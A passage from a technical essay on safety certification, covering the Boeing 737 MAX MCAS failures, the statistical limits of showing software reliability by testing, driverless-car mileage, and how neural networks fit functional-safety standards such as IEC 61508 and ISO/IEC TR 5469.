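The major class allowed MCAS to rely on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing counted 25 stall warnings, mostly caused by faults in these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, or about one in 10 million hours. That rate is about 100 times lower than the limit for a major failure and close to the limit for a hazardous one, but about 100 times too high for a catastrophic one. Regulators would also have forbidden reliance on a single sensor if the failure had been classed as catastrophic. One sensor was therefore acceptable only if the pilots could be relied on to cope. Because of the major class, Boeing also did not have to do the detailed failure analyses required for a hazardous or catastrophic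 one, which KNKT thought could have exposed the weakness.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

In March 2016, Boeing changed MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall at low speed. The change let the software move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, about four times as far as before, while the limit at high speed hardly changed.

Boeing reviewed the hazard class after this change but left it at major. It reasoned that the most dangerous case was at high speed, where little had changed. The investigators' report is inconsistent about how Boeing checked the low-speed case. One passage says pilots tried the maximum movement in the simulator and rated it minor, while another says no simulation reached 2.5 degrees. Either way, Boeing did not simulate repeated activations. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed them and judged them no worse than a single activation, because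 they assumed pilots would trim out each movement.

The higher limit made how quickly the pilots reacted matter much more. MCAS moved the stabiliser about 0.81 degrees in three seconds. With a limit of 0.6 degrees, it would have stopped after about two seconds, before Boeing expected the pilots to react, so a slow pilot would have faced the same movement as a quick one. With a limit of 2.5 degrees, it could run for about nine seconds, so a pilot who reacted after three seconds would face 0.81 degrees and one who took ten would face the full 2.5.

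The limit also applied to each activation separately. When a pilot used the trim switches, MCAS reset, and it could act again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. If the pilot had only partly corrected the previous movement, the next one added to what remained.

The FAA lacked some of the information it needed to question any of this. Boeing did not send it documents detailing the increase in MCAS's power, although FAA flight-test staff knew about the increase, according to Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports that the safety assessment Boeing submitted also omitted the key assumptions about pilots' reactions. In Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a panel of regulators found that Boeing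 had not consistently updated the hazard assessment as MCAS changed, or adequately validated its assumptions.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor was misaligned by about 21 degrees, and KNKT could not establish whether the engineers had tested it successfully. The failure therefore did not come from wear, which is what a failure rate normally describes.

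On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the captain that the aircraft was diving. After several more activations, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, and the crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. The captain reported the faulty speed and altitude readings after landing but did not mention the switches.

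A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning as flight 610. MCAS moved the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the captain kept countering it with the trim switches. He then handed control to the first officer, who did not trim enough. The force needed on the control column rose above 100 pounds, while the regulations allow at most 75. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

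On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The FAA had already ordered a flight manual revision with a description of the fault and instructions to use the cutout switches. The crew used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. The flight recorder showed brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests the switches were back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

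These pilots knew about the override and used it, but it did not save them. A test of whether someone can switch off a system must therefore also check whether they can recover from what it has already done.

The two crashes killed 346 people. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. If they are right, the rules allowed a manufacturer to count pilots as a safeguard without adequate evidence.

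### How quickly did the pilots respond?

The accident investigations and Boeing's own simulator work provide some measured response times:

| Situation | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's assumption | Crew responds to the change | 3 seconds |
| Boeing test pilot in a simulator, 2012 | Diagnosed the problem and responded | More than 10 seconds |
| Lion Air, flight before the crash | Pulled back on the column | 2 to 3 seconds |
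| Same flight | Recognised and understood the problem | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Lion Air 610, first activation | Pulled back on the column | Less than 2 seconds |
| Same activation | Used the trim switches | About 10 seconds |
| Lion Air 610, second activation | Used the trim switches | 8 seconds |
| Ethiopian 302, first activation | Used the trim switches, but not enough | About 12 seconds |

The Lion Air pilots pulled on the column as quickly as Boeing had assumed. But pulling did not stop MCAS, and the pilots took much longer to trim or work out what was wrong. A test that timed only the first reaction would have supported Boeing's assumption.

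Boeing also had evidence against the assumption. According to CBS News, the test pilot who took more than 10 seconds called the condition "catastrophic", and Boeing recorded the result in six internal reports over several years but did not tell the FAA. CBS News puts the assumed response time at about four seconds, not three. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says this assumption was one of the factors that put the failure in the major class. The test result did not change the credit Boeing claimed for the human response.

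Under FAA guidance, when testers simulate an autopilot failure during a climb or in cruise, the pilot should wait at least three seconds after recognising it before starting to recover. In these tests, the aircraft must therefore tolerate at least the delay that Boeing treated as the longest to expect from a crew.

One crew in three recovered. If nine crews in ten could handle this fault, the chance that two or more of three would fail is only about 3%. But the sample is tiny and may leave out crews who dealt with a similar fault and never reported it.

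The crews also faced more alerts than the simulator pilots had. The false sensor reading that triggered MCAS also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB points out that Boeing's tests moved the stabiliser without any of these alerts. The same fault caused the dangerous movement and made it harder for the pilots to diagnose. This is a common-cause failure, like the blocked pipe in the pressure vessel example.

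These times come from one kind of fault in one aircraft type, so they do not show how quickly a driver or plant operator would react. General figures are hard to find. A joint FAA and industry study concluded in 2002 that there were no methods for estimating the probability of human error with a particular system design. In 2019 the NTSB thought better methods probably existed, but was concerned that they were still neither common nor required in certification.

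### What evidence should a human safeguard need?

The 737 MAX case supports requiring engineers to justify the credit they claim for a human as they would for any other safeguard. If they can't show that people will intervene successfully, they should assign the level the system would need with no one there to intervene.

If 29 randomly chosen drivers all recover from a fault, a tester can be 95% confident that at least 90% of such drivers would, which is enough for C2. For C1, 299 drivers would all have to recover. One failure would increase the number needed.

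A test of whether people can override a failing system should use ordinary pilots or drivers. They should face the real fault with all its alarms, at the system's full authority, until they recover or lose control. Engineers should repeat the test whenever they increase that authority. Independent people should run it, since investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times even during the 737 MAX's recertification.

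People in a simulator know something is about to go wrong, so they react faster than they would on an ordinary day. That is a good reason to treat simulator results as an upper limit on the credit a human could deserve. But even a test under these favorable conditions can show that an assumption is wrong, as Boeing's did in 2012.

Another objection is that the rule gives too little weight to people, who often handle problems that no designer foresaw. Joint Authorities Technical Review attributes aviation's excellent safety record directly to human capabilities, and the crew on the flight before the Lion Air crash saved their aircraft. Under the rule, the crew can still intervene, but a manufacturer cannot use an ability that nobody has measured to justify doing less work on the machine. The extra assurance may sometimes be unnecessary, and it may not be worth the cost for systems that can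 do little harm.

Manufacturers could instead train people to respond better. This is reasonable if they test the result and repeat the training, since skills fade. Boeing, by contrast, wanted the 737 MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training, and MCAS helped achieve this. During certification, the description of MCAS was also removed from the draft crew manual. As a result, most of the pilots who were supposed to be a safeguard against MCAS had never heard of it.

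The most reliable option may be to reduce the system's authority until the human's task is easy. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree and does not activate repeatedly on a false reading. Boeing also limited its movement so that pilots can always override it with the control column, according to Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*. Like the cap on steering torque, this limit lets pilots keep control by pulling back, which is what they naturally do first. Engineers can test whether pulling back is enough much more easily than whether a crew will identify an unfamiliar fault while several alarms are sounding.

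## Can the required reliability be shown by testing?

Testing can support a claim of a modest failure rate, or of a strict one for functions that act only occasionally. But no practical amount of testing before a system enters service can show that it will fail dangerously less than once in a billion hours. This follows from a short calculation that applies equally to a relay, a car and an AI agent.

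### The 3/r rule

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). A tester who has seen no failures can rule out any rate that would have made such a clean run unlikely. At 95% confidence, "unlikely" means a chance of less than 5%:

e^(−rt) = 0.05, so rt = ln 20 ≈ 3, and t ≈ 3/r

To claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 hours with 95% confidence, the tester therefore needs about 3,000 hours without a failure. At 99% confidence, claiming a failure rate below r takes 4.6/r hours. For a function that acts on demand, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of failure on each demand, so the tester needs about 3/p successes in a row for 95% confidence. The 299 drivers needed for a C1 rating came from this calculation. A tester who sees one failure needs about 4.7/r hours to claim a rate below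 r with 95% confidence.

The table applies the rule to the SIL bands. In each range, the smaller number supports the highest failure rate in the band and the larger number supports the lowest.

| Level | Demands without failure | Hours without failure | Years for a single unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 to 300 | 300,000 to 3 million | 34 to 340 |
| SIL 2 | 300 to 3,000 | 3 million to 30 million | 340 to 3,400 |
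| SIL 3 | 3,000 to 30,000 | 30 million to 300 million | 3,400 to 34,000 |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 to 300,000 | 300 million to 3 billion | 34,000 to 340,000 |

Published tables differ in which end of the band they use. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, use the smaller numbers of hours. An advisory annex to IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, uses the larger ones. Braband and Schäbe mix the two. They quote 3 million hours for SIL 1, which is ten times what the rule gives for the top of that band, and 300 million for SIL 4, which is exactly what the rule gives for the top of that band.

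The difference matters because a system that ran for 3 million hours without a failure would qualify for SIL 1 under one table and SIL 2 under the other. The smaller amount of testing is enough to show that a system belongs in a band, but a company whose risk analysis requires a particular figure should test against that figure. The trip on the pressure vessel is allowed to fail on at most 2 demands in 1,000, so it needs 1,500 demands without a failure, although 300 would put it in SIL 2.

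Test demands are much easier to collect than operating hours. If a simulator can present one realistic overpressure a minute, 1,500 demands take about a day, and the 300,000 at the strict end of SIL 4 take seven months. Testing a function that works continuously cannot be sped up this way. A manufacturer with 10,000 units in service collects 88 million hours a year, enough for the least strict end of SIL 3, but only after it has sold the units. Braband and Schäbe say such totals are hard to reach in practice.

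### What the calculation assumes

Ladkin and Littlewood heard from assessors that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from past operation and claim a SIL. This generally doesn't work, because most records don't meet the formula's conditions. Future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones, the chance of failure must stay constant, each run must be independent of earlier runs, and someone must have noticed every failure.

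Past and future inputs have to match exactly. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. The operating record will probably not include that mode, because nobody thought it relevant. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there, even though its inputs differ from the old ones in only one respect. In one case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, but the program soon stopped working as intended after they switched on a GPS jammer.

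Test runs are not independent if the program keeps state between them. Daniels and Tudor describe a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run. After 65,535 correct runs, the rule supports a claim of less than 1 failure in 20,000 demands, which is SIL 4, and the program fails on the next run. A program that mishandles 29 February could run correctly from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, about 35,000 hours, and fail the next day. Running more copies at the same time would not have exposed the fault, because they all share the same calendar.

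Daniels and Tudor conclude that the model is fundamentally flawed for most software, though it might suit an interlock with no memory. Ladkin and Littlewood defend the statistics, but their conditions exclude most of the same programs, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both would accept the method for a simple protection function that returns to a known starting state after each use, as some nuclear protection systems do. Ladkin and Littlewood add that a program with some memory can qualify if engineers can treat each sequence of inputs between restarts as a single input.

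Detecting every failure is also harder than it looks, because someone has to know the right answer for each test, and a harmless outcome can hide a failure. Computers can now run far more simulated tests than they could in the 1990s, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that testing is then limited by how far anyone can trust the simulator and the program that checks the answers.

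### The 1993 arguments about 10⁻⁹

Showing by testing that a system meets the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour takes 3 billion failure-free hours. The world had about 27,000 commercial jets in 2021, according to Daniels and Tudor. If all of them ran the same program and each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would need 37 years to accumulate those hours.

Two papers from 1993 examined whether anything could reduce this total. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA took a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that failure rate, even with 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

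Butler and Finelli then considered reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from how quickly it improves as testers find and fix its bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after testers fixed its first bug and on less than 0.1% after they fixed its sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the experiment's other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates are optimistic because they assume the trend continues perfectly.

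Redundant programs don't avoid the problem either. Suppose three versions of a program vote, each fails on one run in a million, and they run once a second. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they don't, the rate could be anything from zero to about one failure in 100 hours. Nobody can establish independence by testing, because two versions might fail together only once in 10 million hours. A team could test for 100 years, probably see no such failures, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

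*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached the same conclusion from probability theory. It showed that if an observer has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is only 50%. After 1,000 hours without a failure, for example, such an observer should give the program an even chance of failing in the next 1,000.

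They also found that testing brings diminishing returns, because bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. In tests of one military command system, total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

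The reliability engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence they can collect. Littlewood and Strigini did not propose a universal limit, although later writers often quote them as if they had. They recommended designing the system around a program so that the program doesn't have to be this reliable. British nuclear regulators take this approach when they require a second system.

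### What could replace the missing hours?

The most common reply is that an assessor already knows who wrote the program, how they wrote it and how their earlier programs performed. Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the test results.

Prior confidence in a program reduces the testing needed by less than one might expect. Suppose an assessor wants 95% confidence that a program's dangerous failure rate is no more than r per hour, and is 90% sure before testing that it has no dangerous bugs. To be safe, she assumes that if it does have one, it fails at just over r, the hardest case to detect. She then needs about 0.75/r hours of testing without a failure, a quarter of the usual number. For r = 10⁻⁹, that is still 750 million hours. An assessor who starts out 50% sure needs 2.9/r hours, which saves almost nothing. One who starts out 95% sure needs no tests, so testing adds nothing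 to the claim. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that someone who wants a typical time to failure of a million hours and will test for only 1,000 must essentially believe in the million already.

Conservative Bayesian inference is based on this cautious treatment of prior belief. It avoids a common weakness of Bayesian methods, in which a convenient assumption about the unknown failure rate makes the answer more optimistic without this being obvious. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that assessors should also treat their own doubt formally. If an expert is 99% sure that a program fails on less than 1 demand in 10,000, the worst case for the remaining 1% is a program that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand could therefore be as high as about 1 in 100, and almost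 all of that comes from the expert's doubt rather than the claimed failure rate.

Mathematical proof is a more promising reply for small programs because it covers every input, including ones that no test would reach. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 1993 that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said there were no such cases yet. Daniels and Tudor consider automated proof practical today, citing a 2018 trial at Warwick University on car software with 48 planted errors. Human reviewers, a commercial checking tool and a proof tool each found all 48. The proof tool also found an unplanted error and worked 60% to 80% faster. However, Tudor's company makes the proof tool, and the trial counted errors found in a few functions, not failures in service. Even a perfect proof only shows that the program matches its formal description,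 which may be wrong.

Other methods estimate rare failures from common behaviour. Levy and Perl propose one for certifying AI. It makes many small random changes to an input, records how confident the neural network is in its best wrong answer each time, and fits a normal distribution to the results. The far end of the curve then gives the probability of an error that may never have occurred in the sample. On networks of about 300 neurons, the estimates came within 1% of the exact answer. But an error of one percentage point would be too large to distinguish 1 failure in 1,000 from 1 in a billion. An estimate of an extremely low failure rate would also depend mostly on the assumption that the normal distribution fits where there is the least data, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that it does not always fit.

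### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Cars have an easier target than airliners. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, or about one in 3 million hours at 30 mph. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure rule to this rate. Driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph would take more than 12 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show this before the cars went on sale.

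Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes longer. By the RAND method, showing a fatality rate 20% below the human rate would take about 5 billion miles, during which about 43 people would die. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) repeated the comparison with conservative Bayesian inference and two standard Bayesian methods. The conservative result was considerably more cautious than RAND's, and all the methods required a prohibitive number of miles.

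A commercial fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, can now reach 275 million miles in less than two years. Until then, its record gives stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths, because injuries are about 70 times as common. The American rate in 2013 was 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's rate was no higher. At the same confidence level, 20 injuries in 100 million miles would show that its rate was below 30 per 100 million miles. Operators such as Waymo can therefore use injury statistics to argue for deployment.

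However, the comparison is fair only if the human drivers used similar roads in similar conditions. A low injury rate also does not guarantee a low death rate, because a car that avoids nearly all minor collisions could still have a rare fault that makes it drive into a crowd.

### What a software update does to the evidence

The 3/r rule applies to one version of a program. Daniels and Tudor say that any change, including a fix for a failure found in testing, restarts the count unless the developers can justify keeping the earlier data. Running for 10,000 hours with ten failures and ten fixes is much weaker evidence than running for 10,000 hours without a failure, even though neither program has known bugs at the end.

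Suppose a taxi fleet drives 300 million miles in a year with no deaths, which is enough to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. If the operator updates the software every month, each version drives only 25 million miles. That mileage alone can show only that a version's death rate is below 12 per 100 million miles, a limit 11 times the human rate.

If engineers can show that an update, such as a change to the seat-heater menu, cannot affect the driving software, the evidence from earlier miles still applies. If the update changes the driving software itself, an operator could treat the old record as prior evidence, but how much it should count depends on how confident the operator is that the update did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. They also reported that some large systems eventually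 reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

Freezing the software would keep the evidence valid but leave every known bug unfixed. An operator who finds a dangerous fault should fix it and then claim a lower reliability until the new version has its own record. The operator could limit where the cars drive in the meantime.

### What does process rigour buy?

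At the strictest levels, most of the evidence that software is reliable enough has to come from how developers worked. IEC 61508 does not require developers to demonstrate the software's share of a SIL's failure rate, and Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which a developer had done so adequately.

A good record with a method helps only a little. If a method has succeeded on all n previous projects and an assessor has no other information, the chance of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), according to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula. After ten successes out of ten, the next program still has about an 8% chance of missing its target. The calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that someone checked whether the old ones succeeded.

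Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011 and found little hard evidence that the recommended practices work. They called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL proves. They thought it reasonable in principle to require stricter practices for more critical software, but they objected to treating those practices as evidence of a particular failure rate. They thought the practices were better evidence that the program may have no dangerous bugs.

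Aviation has the best record. Daniels and Tudor report that in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed under DO-178B or C failed to meet its requirements. A fleet of 20,000 jets flying 3,000 hours a year throughout that time would have flown 1.8 billion hours, and the 3/r rule would put the rate of such losses below about 1.7 per billion hours. This is close to the 10⁻⁹ limit, but the estimate is generous because many of the earlier jets carried older software.

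But the record covers the whole industry, so it cannot show that Level A software is safer than Level B. The C-130J analysis found no significant difference between them. The record also leaves out accidents in which the requirements were wrong, such as the 2007 runway overrun of an Airbus A320 at São Paulo. The software was designed to deploy a reverser only if both thrust levers were at idle or in reverse, and the pilot had pulled only one into reverse because the other engine's reverser was out of order.

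Ladkin (2005) advises engineers to stop claiming ultra-low failure rates that they can't demonstrate. Others oppose assigning any failure probability to design mistakes, arguing that it wastes effort and invites self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that without probabilities, nobody can say which practices produce safer systems. They also consider a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ an hour a reasonable requirement for aircraft, even though testing cannot confirm that a system meets it.

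It seems most useful to measure software reliability wherever possible. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows that this can be done in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case, so standards are unlikely to require it. A developer who only follows the standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk. Measurement seems useful for proofs too. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a supposedly proven property turned out to be false.

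## Why do learned components fit the existing standards badly?

The standards assume that someone designed the software to meet stated requirements and can explain what each part does. Developers don't design a learned component's behaviour this way. To build a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, they run an algorithm that adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples. The code that runs the network is short and ordinary, and developers could write it to the strictest level. But the network's behaviour comes from the weights, which the standards' software methods barely cover.

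### Requirements that engineers can trace to code

DO-178C's traceability rules suit the spoiler program, where a reviewer can name the requirement behind `throttles_idle`. Nobody can do this for one weight among millions in a neural network. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map weights to particular functions, so they conclude that a network cannot meet the traceability objectives.

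Learned components also lack a detailed requirement. Engineers can write "detect pedestrians", but they can't specify which patterns of pixels count as a pedestrian. The National Academies treat the training examples as the network's specification and point out that it will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Developers have to assume that the network's response to an input between two examples will fall between the correct answers for those examples.

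Training examples can also specify the wrong thing. One system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. People have to draw and label a box around each object in the training images, and a missing box is in effect a mistake in a requirement. To find such mistakes, reviewers might have to check a million images instead of reading a requirements document.

### Coverage that means something

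When tests of the spoiler program missed part of a decision, MC/DC exposed the gap. A network's code has almost no decisions, because it does the same arithmetic for every input:

```
for layer in network:
    x = max(0, weights[layer] * x + offsets[layer])
```

Processing one image executes every line of the network's code, so a single test achieves statement coverage even if the weights are random numbers. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input covered 100% of the code.

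Coverage is supposed to reveal functions that no requirement calls for. A network that treats snow as evidence of a bear has such a function, but coverage doesn't reveal it because it runs on the same lines of code as the intended one. Researchers have proposed coverage measures for networks, though Dmitriev and colleagues thought that such new methods were often immature. According to the National Academies, existing methods can mathematically prove that some small changes to an image will not change a network's answer, but they do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing.

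### A clean split between random and systematic faults

The errors of a network with fixed weights look systematic, since the same image gives the same wrong answer every time, in every car. Under the definition in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar can remove a systematic failure. But engineers usually can't find the cause in the weights and correct it, so they retrain the network on more examples and measure how often the new version errs.

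Developers describe a neural network by its error rate, as they would a relay, although its errors recur on the same input, as software mistakes do. The existing standards treat hardware failures and software mistakes separately, and neither approach suits a network. The hardware rules give credit for redundancy because two relays rarely wear out together, but two copies of a network make the same mistake on the same image. The software rules rely on careful work to remove mistakes before release, whereas developers release a network knowing that it still makes some.

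### Failure as departure from a specification

Suppose a car hits an overturned lorry because its neural network classified the white roof as open sky. The camera, the chip and the code all worked, and the network computed exactly what its weights define, so in ISO 26262's terms nothing malfunctioned.

ISO 21448 covers this case, as it does fog that blinds a working camera. According to Simkin (2021), a presentation on vehicle standards, it applies to hazards that arise because the vehicle's intended function is insufficiently specified or because the parts that carry it out have performance limits. The 2022 edition also has an annex on machine learning, according to ISO/IEC. A carmaker can no longer exclude the lorry crash from its safety work on the grounds that nothing broke, but the standard does not make the network's limits any easier to find.

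### Thirty-six errors an hour

Suppose a camera network processes 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and errs on 1 frame in 1,000. It then makes 36 errors an hour. ASIL D allows about one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours, so the network seems to be 3.6 billion times over the limit.

The two figures measure different things. The ASIL D target leaves out software and counts only dangerous failures, while most of the 36 errors may be harmless, such as a bus labelled as a lorry. A car also does not have to act on a single frame. If a crash is possible only when the network misses a pedestrian in ten consecutive frames, and the errors are independent, the chance of ten such misses in a row is 1 in 10³⁰.

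But consecutive frames look almost the same, so the errors are not independent. Suppose the network misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in every frame, perhaps because that person is carrying a large sheet of plywood, and the car must detect 20 pedestrians an hour to avoid hitting them. It will then fail to detect one of them about every 500 hours. An error rate of 1 frame in 1,000 is compatible with either result. The frame error rate doesn't show which errors matter or how they cluster, and engineers need to know both to compare the network with a safety target.

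### What "not recommended" meant

For industrial systems, the current edition of IEC 61508 rates "Artificial intelligence / fault correction" as "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4. According to Braband and Schäbe, this entry refers to something narrower than artificial intelligence in general. The standard describes systems that forecast faults, correct them and support maintenance, using rules that developers can derive from the specification. The next entry, which has the same rating, is dynamic reconfiguration, where a system rearranges itself after a fault.

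Braband and Schäbe infer that the objection is to a control system that responds to its own faults unpredictably. A network that recognises pedestrians performs the system's normal function, so they argue that the entry does not rule it out. Their reading fits the text, but an engineer who accepts it still has no method to follow. Two researchers from the German social accident insurers' institute for occupational safety wrote in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that IEC 61508 contained no usable information on AI.

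### Spending part of the failure budget on the model

Braband and Schäbe regard machine learning as statistical curve fitting, so its errors have a probability, and they propose counting that probability toward the SIL's limit on random failures. For SIL 1, where a function may fail on at most 1 demand in 10, they allow a failure probability of 0.05 for the hardware and 0.05 for the model.

Their example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measured number. They assume that the number follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, for each kind of object, and that calling a left object "right" is dangerous. The calculation has three steps:

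- The system estimates the average and spread of left objects from a sample. To be cautious, the developers use pessimistic limits for both, each with a 0.0125 chance of being wrong.
- These two chances use up 0.025 of the model's budget, which leaves 0.025 for misclassification.
- If the developers knew the true average and spread, they would have to put the boundary 1.96 standard deviations above the average left object. With a sample of only 100, the pessimistic limits push it to about 2.6.

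The method's main weakness is clearest at SIL 4, which they leave as an exercise for the reader. SIL 4 allows 1 failure in 10,000 demands, so the same split leaves 0.000025 for misclassification and puts the boundary about 4.1 standard deviations out, before any allowance for the sample. Only 1 left object in 40,000 lies that far from the average, so most samples would contain none, and the estimate would depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose the true distribution is logistic, which has a similar bell shape and the same spread but slightly fatter tails. At SIL 1, errors would then be about 11% more common than calculated, but at SIL 4 they would be about 25 times as common.

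A developer could test the classifier directly instead of assuming a curve. By the 3/p rule, 60 correct answers in a row would support the SIL 1 allowance of 0.05, and 60,000 would support the SIL 4 allowance. But the test cases still have to resemble those the system will encounter, which Braband and Schäbe also require of the training data.

A random-failure budget also suits parts that fail independently. If 10,000 machines use the same classifier, they can all misclassify the same kind of unusual object, perhaps on the same day. Braband and Schäbe add that developers can't simply count errors, because some matter more than others, and weighting them is hard when the inputs are complex.

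They acknowledge that their example is academic, since a real developer would not know the true distribution. They therefore challenge anyone to make a safety argument under an accepted standard for a classifier, given a set of points on a plane in two classes and no knowledge of how the points arose. If nobody can, they think at least some kinds of AI cannot be used for safety. Until someone succeeds, they see two ways to avoid an extensive assessment: using AI where its errors have no critical consequences, or having a simple conventional system with the required SIL check every dangerous decision.

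### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469, published in January 2024, was written for engineers who want to use AI in or around a safety function. It is a technical report, so it describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. It classifies each use of AI by where it sits in relation to the safety function. The examples for A1, B1 and B2 below are illustrative:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
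|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | A network looks for faults in the system's own parts |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the logic for an automatic trip |
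| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool writes the code for a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An AI controller changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it | An AI program runs in a closed-off part of the computer |

The second scale has three technology classes. AI is in class I if developers can build and review it using existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional measures, and class III has no accepted method yet. Engineers combine the class with the usage level for a qualitative indication of the risk.

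The KAN article criticised both scales while TR 5469 was still a draft. The usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is, so an AI that stops a blade from bruising a hand and one that shuts down a reactor would both be A1. The levels therefore roughly measure authority but not severity, and engineers still need a SIL. The report existed because functional safety standards did not address AI, so the article also argued that technology classes should not depend only on compliance with those standards. It would have preferred classes based on the technology's own features, such as how fully it can be described.

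A usage level can also be hard to assign. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that predicts how leaked hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the situation. The paper assigns the AI to level D because the emergency shutdown is separate and uses conventional logic. But if a wrong prediction reassured the operators, they might let hydrogen build up until the shutdown had to act. Level C seems a better fit, because ISO/IEC's example of that level is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The nuclear regulators' AI for choosing turbine maintenance jobs would be in level C for the same reason.

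TR 5469 warns against letting a system keep learning in use, because its behaviour gradually moves away from what its developers tested. For AI that existing standards can't cover directly, it suggests choosing the properties the system needs and setting acceptance criteria for each stage of building and running it.

### From advice to requirements

TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, will turn some of this advice into requirements. According to DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence*, the first of its three parts sets requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and for AI tools that help to develop safety functions. Engineers will use it together with the existing standards. The second part gives guidance and the third gives examples.

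ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is not finished. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and the hydrogen paper still cited TS 22440 as a committee draft in October. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440 for class II software, so if that edition appears first, developers of such software will have to wait for TS 22440 or work from a draft.

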